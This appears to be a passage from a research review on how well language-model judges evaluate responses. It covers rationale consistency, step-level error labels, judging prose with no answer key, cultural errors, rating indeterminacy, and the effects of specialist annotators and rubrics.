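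GPT-6 misses only 6.9% of JudgeBench pairs. If it judged like the step-checker with q at 0.5, flawed winners could make up at most about 14% of the benchmark, even if they caused all its errors. But GPT-6 may well prioritize the right answer, as its verdict on the parachutist suggests. In that case, its score would not limit how many winners could be flawed.

Prioritizing the final answer over the reasoning is sensible when someone only needs the number. It is a flaw in a judge that marks students' work or rewards a model for its reasoning, and developers who tune a judge on final-answer labels will encourage it.

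### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge that misunderstands both responses still has an even chance of picking the winner by luck, and a lucky pick counts fully toward its pairwise accuracy.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with people's. They took response pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, and the researchers kept pairs with three to seven points. Each of 19 judges gave a verdict and a fixed number of reasons, such as its top five. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the human points and scored each match from 0 to 1.

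For each pair, the researchers divided the best total match score by the number of human points. A judge's "rationale consistency" is the average of this ratio over all pairs. Each reason can match only one point, so a judge can't get credit for several points by giving one broad reason.

In one example, a user wants adverts for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100". The annotator preferred response B and made four points:

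- A leaves out the product's name.
- A uses hashtags.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 matched three of the four points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini cited B's emoji as a strength and A's failure to mention the character limit as a weakness, but did not check whether A kept to the limit.

Over the whole test, the two models chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise scored close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but well below it on rationale consistency. Even the best judges scored only around 0.4 on this measure.

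The results don't depend much on which model does the matching, since two different matchers gave nearly identical scores (R² = 0.983). The ranking of judges was also similar on a set of creative-writing pairs with different annotators (rank correlation 0.85).

But a judge can give good reasons and still score low. The human points serve as the answer key, so a valid reason that the annotator did not mention earns no credit. A false reason only takes up one of the judge's five places. When there are seven human points, a judge limited to five reasons cannot score above 71%.

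The key can also be wrong. "Count limit 100" could mean 100 words, in which case A stays within the limit and the annotator's third point is mistaken. Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests that a person's written explanation may not be the real reason for their preference, and the same could be true of a judge's rationale. These problems affect the absolute scores more than the gap between o3 and o3-mini, because both models were scored against the same key.

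A training experiment gives better evidence that the reasons matter. Wang and colleagues trained a judge on HelpSteer3, rewarding it with a score for its reasons if its verdict was right and zero if it was wrong, so a right verdict with no matching reasons received no reward. The judge reached 82.0% on JudgeBench and 87.1% on RM-Bench, about 7 and 3 points more than a judge trained on verdicts alone. Its rationale consistency rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone lowered it. Learning people's reasons for their preferences evidently helped the judge on questions with checkable answers, even though the training labels recorded preferences.

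### Step labels, planted errors and graded rationales

The most direct remedy is to have people mark each step of a solution. This takes expert time, but it would be affordable for a benchmark as small as JudgeBench. Mang and colleagues paid doctoral students $27.50 an hour. At that rate, having three reviewers spend 15 minutes each on every winning response in GPT-4o's 350 pairs would take about 260 hours and cost about $7,200. Specialists in subjects such as law or chemistry would cost more.

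Labelling reasoning only as sound or flawed would still mislead. Mang and colleagues' second model, trained to reason more carefully, solved the reflection problem properly by noticing that two rounds cancel out, but then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) in an unnecessary final check. The error analysis lists this solution as flawed, alongside the one that was right by coincidence. Labels need to record whether the error affects the argument for the answer, and reviewers will sometimes disagree about that.

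Using a model as the reviewer is cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 295 of the 304 flawed solutions in Mang and colleagues' human-checked sample, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 sound ones. The paper describes these false rejections as very few, yet they make up 24% of Gemini's rejections. If 10% of a benchmark's winners were flawed and Gemini made errors at the same rates, it would reject about 25 of every 100 winners, 15 of them sound. Nearly all of the remaining 75 would be sound. Gemini would therefore be useful for removing doubtful pairs but unreliable for relabelling them, and the pairs it removed might include many of the hardest.

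Guo and colleagues tested whether models find more flaws when they check one step at a time. The scores below are F1 for identifying flawed solutions, and the costs are for the whole test.

| Model | Method | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Whole solution | 52.9% | $0.84 |
| | Whole solution, with a list of error types | 66.7% | not given |
| | Step by step, with the list | 74.3% | $2.18 |
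| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Whole solution | 75.9% | $0.37 |
| | Whole solution, with a list of error types | 82.8% | not given |
| | Step by step, with the list | 83.4% | $0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole solution | 83.3% | $9.32 |

Checking each step helped QwQ considerably. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained almost as much from the list of error types alone, and with the full method it matched a much more expensive model. But when most solutions are flawed, even a checker that rejects everything gets a high F1 score. It would score 75% on the 146 problems with final answers, where 88 solutions had flawed reasoning. Checking steps sequentially also took QwQ 23.8 hours, compared with 8.0 hours for checking whole solutions, although running the step checks in parallel reduced the time to 9.9 hours.

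Researchers can plant an error in a sound solution instead of searching for one, so they know where it is. If the final answer stays the same, the original and altered solutions form a process-error pair, and a judge cannot identify the better solution by comparing final answers. These pairs take little effort to make, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and they do not always make a solution worse. Land and Bikel found RM-Bench pairs in which the attempt to insert an error had failed and the two responses were equivalent.

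In one RewardBench code pair, the task is to average the integers from n to m and round to the nearest integer. The program labelled correct rounds (m + n)/2 down, while the program labelled buggy rounds (m + n + 1)/2 down. Land and Bikel call the label wrong because the supposedly buggy program follows the usual convention of rounding halves up. But the average is always either a whole number or halfway between two, so the programs differ only on ties, and which one is correct depends on a rounding convention that the task, as they summarise it, does not specify.

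Grading a judge's rationales tests whether it identified the right things. Wang and colleagues argue that grading rationales adds little work when annotators already explain their choices, but annotators can disagree. Three annotators labelled each of the 350 samples in their creative-writing set, and the researchers discarded 143 because of disagreements. Rationales should be easier to grade on pairs with a known error, since the grader can check whether the judge identified the faulty step.

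The same approach can be used to grade solutions. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem, then trained a small model to score solutions out of 10 using that scheme. Writing the scheme takes one Gemini call per problem, whereas having Gemini score every step of about ten solutions would take around 200. The small model identified flawed solutions with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a similar model given only a list of error types. Of the solutions to which the small model gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed.

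Using these scores as the reward in training reduced Miracle Steps from 175 to 50 in an automated count, but errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions. Gemini both wrote the marking schemes and did the counting, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini's criteria. In the sample that people checked, about 33% of the correct answers from the model trained this way had flawed reasoning, compared with 38% for the model trained on final answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

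The remedy depends on what the judge is for. If the judge only has to pick right answers, it is enough to remove test pairs whose winning answer has flawed reasoning, and an automatic checker can do most of this filtering. A judge that will reward reasoning in training needs a test with step labels or process-error pairs. The small *PRIME* experiment supports this, since a test that included derivations predicted training results better than a test of final answers alone.

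## Tasks where no answer can be checked

Correctness benchmarks leave out requests that have no answer key, such as a condolence letter, a bedtime story or advice about a difficult colleague. Wang and colleagues note in their HelpSteer3-Preference paper that nobody can easily verify a story's creativity, pace or plot. Correctness labels also don't distinguish between two correct answers, even if one explains the matter far better.

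In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected five models' answers to 243 mostly everyday instructions in seven languages, which gave 2,205 response pairs. For each pair, one annotator chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Annotators rated 72.4% of pairs equally truthful, but only 13.8% equal in overall quality. So in at least 58.6% of pairs (72.4 − 13.8), they preferred one answer overall but rated both equally truthful.

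That share would be lower for hard technical questions, because the researchers favoured English instructions that need no special expertise to assess. Annotators may also have recorded ties where they missed an error. Still, the criteria conflicted in only 10.2% of pairs, with one answer winning on one specific criterion and the other answer winning on another. For requests like these, Tan and colleagues' strict ordering would usually come down to preference, its last step, and the result would rarely differ from a reader's own choice.

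### Human judgment as the proper standard

A rater's vote on a mathematics problem is imperfect evidence of whether an answer is correct, which someone could establish without the vote. For a condolence letter, the judgment of the people who receive it is the standard. If they find the letter cold, no further test could show that it was good. A crowd worker who skims two letters for 20 seconds may still be a poor guide to how the recipients would judge them.

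Some faults are visible only to readers who know the culture. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in model responses, describes a story set in Bangladesh in which a character sits in a coffee shop, though local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Neither story states a falsehood that an answer checker could find.

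Ranking style last also gives the wrong result when clarity or length matters most. If a parent asks how to explain gravity to a six-year-old, "The Earth pulls things towards it" is a better answer than a paragraph on curved spacetime, though it is less accurate. Tan and colleagues could reply that their first criterion, following the instructions, covers this case because the parent asked for something a child could understand.

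That reply works well for explicit limits, since a program can count the words in a fifty-word summary. For the gravity question, someone has to judge whether a six-year-old would follow the answer, and under the strict ordering that judgment comes before correctness. The label then depends on human judgment from the first step and loses the main advantage of a correctness label. Correctness still matters, because a clear answer can teach the child something false. But here it works better as a minimum requirement than as a quality that always outranks clarity.

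### How judges perform without an answer key

Li and colleagues tested three judges on two samples of prose from HaluEval. One had 400 summaries, which the judges could compare with the source documents. The other had 200 general chatbot responses with no reference material. People had labelled half of these responses as containing hallucinations, meaning invented content.

| Judge | Agreement on summaries | Agreement on responses without a reference | Average confidence without a reference |
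|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 69.8% | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 69.0% | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.3% | 56.0% | 0.96 |

Guessing would match half the labels on the general responses. With 200 responses, the margin of error is about seven points, so none of the three judges clearly beat guessing. JEV's confidence didn't help identify its mistakes either. In random pairs of one right and one wrong verdict, the wrong verdict had the lower confidence 49.8% of the time, about what chance would give.

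Li and colleagues conclude that no judge they tested is usable on prose without a reference. The evidence supports this for these three judges and this task, but the labels record hallucination, not quality. Whether a response contains invented content is a factual question, and the judges lacked the material to answer it. The result does not show much about whether they could pick the better of two letters. Some of the disagreement may also come from bad labels, which were common among the HaluEval answers that the reviewers rechecked. The test did not include GPT-6.

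*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judgments of quality. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other long texts, with reference judgments from experts. The texts average about 9,250 tokens, compared with 446 for the answers in JudgeBench. Across eight judges and four prompting methods, accuracy averaged 56.4%, and the best combination reached 67.4%.

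On 526 pairs of creative writing, judges given a plain prompt picked the text people preferred 57.7% of the time on average. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning turned off, scored 61.6%, although GPT-5.2 had beaten the same Qwen model by 22 points in Li and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench. GPT-5.2 was also much less consistent on the creative pairs. When the order of the texts was swapped, it chose the same position both times on 46.0% of pairs, compared with 16.0% for Qwen. Inconsistency does not explain Qwen's lead, because, assuming neither judge declared ties, about 64% of Qwen's consistent verdicts were right, compared with about 55% of GPT-5.2's. For these two models at least, skill at recognising correct answers did not carry over to recognising the writing that people preferred.

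Length can also hide a failure to answer the question. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on software syntax and related topics, with only a few sentences on orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

*PRIMEAPE* shows why human labels are needed to decide when a preference for length is excessive. The human annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, so a judge that favors longer answers is not necessarily wrong. The twelve judges chose it in 64.9%. When judging overall quality, they chose the longer answer as often as the annotators did if the two answers were similar in length, but 9.1 percentage points more often if one was at least twice as long as the other.

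Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 68.8%, but always giving the most common label would have scored 66.0%. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators (κ of 0.46 against 0.28). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. The judges also called too few ties, and the annotator had called a tie in 57% of these disagreements.

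Reading a judge's rationale would not have exposed these disagreements with the human labels. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read rationales for verdicts that conflicted with the human label. Most of the rationales argued clearly for the judge's choice, and readers could tell which verdict the judge had given from 87% of them.

### Finding cultural errors

*JuICE* is about finding errors in responses rather than choosing the best response. Models wrote stories, creative ideas and practical advice for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the main local languages. Two native speakers and two language models marked errors in each of the 1,050 responses. The benchmark includes only the 7,470 errors that every person who checked them agreed on.

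The researchers call surface language mistakes and false statements about a culture "thin" errors. "Thick" errors depend on connotation, tone or what a local reader would expect. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found.

Ten models then acted as judges, marking the erroneous passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors in the benchmark, and 46% of the passages it marked matched an error there. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted. Giving judges definitions and examples of each type of error helped them find more of the thick errors.

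The annotators missed many errors too, marking an average of 2.26 per response when the benchmark has about 7.1. They therefore confirmed many errors that they had not noticed themselves, which suggests that native speakers are more reliable at checking a proposed error than at finding every error unaided. The judges' measured precision may also be too low, because a judge is marked wrong when it flags a real error that all four original readers missed, or a passage on which the two native speakers disagreed.

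### More than one defensible verdict

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines rating indeterminacy, a problem that affects all such labels. It occurs when a rater considers more than one verdict reasonable. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each rater is sure of one verdict but the raters choose different ones. Most rating tasks hide this difference because they use forced choice, which makes the rater give a single verdict. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every verdict they consider reasonable.

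Suppose ten people compare two condolence letters, A and B. Two would accept only A as better, two would accept only B, and six think either choice is reasonable. If forced to choose, all six pick B because it is longer. Two language model judges each assess the same pair ten times.

| | Only A reasonable | Only B reasonable | Either reasonable | Forced votes, A–B | Share accepting A | Share accepting B |
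|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2–8 | 80% | 80% |
| Judge P | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8–2 | 80% | 80% |
| Judge Q | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0–10 | 0% | 100% |

The majority label is B, so by that standard Q is right and P is wrong, even though P accepts each letter exactly as often as people do and only breaks ties in the other direction. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the acceptance rates instead, by adding up the squared differences. P's error is then 0, and Q's is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.68.

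The forced votes alone cannot show which judge is better. The same 2–8 split would occur if two people accepted only A and eight accepted only B. The human acceptance rates would then be 20% and 80%, P's error would be 0.36 and Q's would be 0.08. In general, the share of votes for B is

share accepting only B + (share accepting either × chance that they pick B)

Many combinations of these three numbers give 80%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several verdicts seem reasonable.

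Split votes also limit a judge's maximum agreement score. If readers divide 60–40 on every pair, even a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match only 60% of individual votes. An accuracy of 58% would then be close to the maximum, but it would be poor if readers divided 90–10. A score on creative writing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often two readers choose the same text.

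Guerdan and colleagues measured the effect on judge selection using 11 rating tasks that covered properties such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. They gave each judge both kinds of instruction and found that judges resolved doubtful cases very differently from one another. On one fluency task, judges that chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge.

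According to the final version of the paper, the judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to 31% worse in use than those chosen with response sets. In an earlier version, which tested eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on a toxicity task under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked second from last, but Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets.

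However, the human response sets in these experiments were simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people would have accepted a second verdict, within the range they had measured in judges. The results show how badly the usual method can fail under plausible conditions, but not how often it fails.

Adding a tie option with clear instructions for using it would remove much of the problem in pairwise comparison, but the option alone may not be enough. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 95.1% of French pairs ties on naturalness, but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. The answers differed between languages, but a gap that large suggests the annotators also had different ideas of what counts as a tie. Guerdan and colleagues found that, where forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items allowed them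 to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

### Specialists who give reasons

HelpSteer3-Preference is an attempt to improve human labels without an answer key. Its 40,476 response pairs cover general requests, science, code and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part, including science and code specialists and fluent speakers of the other languages. Three to five people independently rated each pair on a six-point scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their rating in one or two sentences. They could search the internet but not use language models.

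These rules address several faults of crowd voting. Specialists can notice errors that lay raters miss, and having to write a reason makes it harder to vote without reading. The code specialists also consider comments and style, which unit tests ignore but which matter to programmers who later edit the code. Still, a written reason is weak evidence that a rater has a firm preference, as Wu's choice-blindness experiment showed.

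The annotators' reported agreement is very high, with a weighted κ of 0.89, partly because of how Wang and colleagues processed the ratings. They kept only the three closest ratings for each pair, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. If five specialists gave −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first response, the rule would keep −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2. The dataset would then record the first response as clearly better, although two of the five specialists preferred the second.

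This filtering is reasonable if the two discarded raters overlooked something. If they wanted a different kind of answer, it removes a legitimate view and makes the remaining raters look more unanimous than the original group. Wang and colleagues attribute large disagreements either to annotators missing something important or to the task being too subjective. A κ calculated before the filtering would better measure how much specialists agree.

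Specialists' habits also affect how strong their preferences appear. Annotators for general requests, science and code worked through one company and usually called one response clearly better. The multilingual annotators worked through another company and most often rated the responses as close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

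### What rubrics can settle

An expert rubric reduces indeterminacy by stating which qualities count. LongJudgeBench gives the clearest evidence of how rubrics affect judges. The table shows the eight judges' average accuracy with only the task, with a rubric, and with reference material such as an expert's report or the correct answer.

| Task | Task only | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
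| Research reports in plain text | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports with original layout | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Scientific surveys: structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| Scientific surveys: content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% |
| Medical reviews: insight | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% |
| Creative writing | 57.7% | 57.8% | none available |
| Whether a final answer is correct | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% |

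Scores below 50% on the reports and surveys don't necessarily mean that judges did worse than guessing, because a judge that gave two texts the same score was marked wrong unless the experts had also tied them. Chen and colleagues also counted it as an error when a judge refused to answer or a text was too long for the judge to read.

The rubric helped most with research reports, where experts had scored qualities that a list can describe. It lowered accuracy on the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews, perhaps because the judges could repeat the criteria but lacked the subject knowledge to apply them. It made no difference for creative writing. A judge may identify originality and emotional force in both texts but weigh them differently from the reader, as *JudgeProfile* found with its attributes.

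A rubric may improve agreement by setting the answer instead of helping raters find it. In the condolence example, the instruction "prefer the shorter letter when both are suitable" would move the six undecided people to A, changing the vote from 2–8 to 8–2 without changing anyone's opinion of either letter. A company that knows its customers want short letters has good reason to write that rule. A general benchmark has no such customers, so its builders should publish the individual ratings along with the final label and let users decide how to handle the disagreements.
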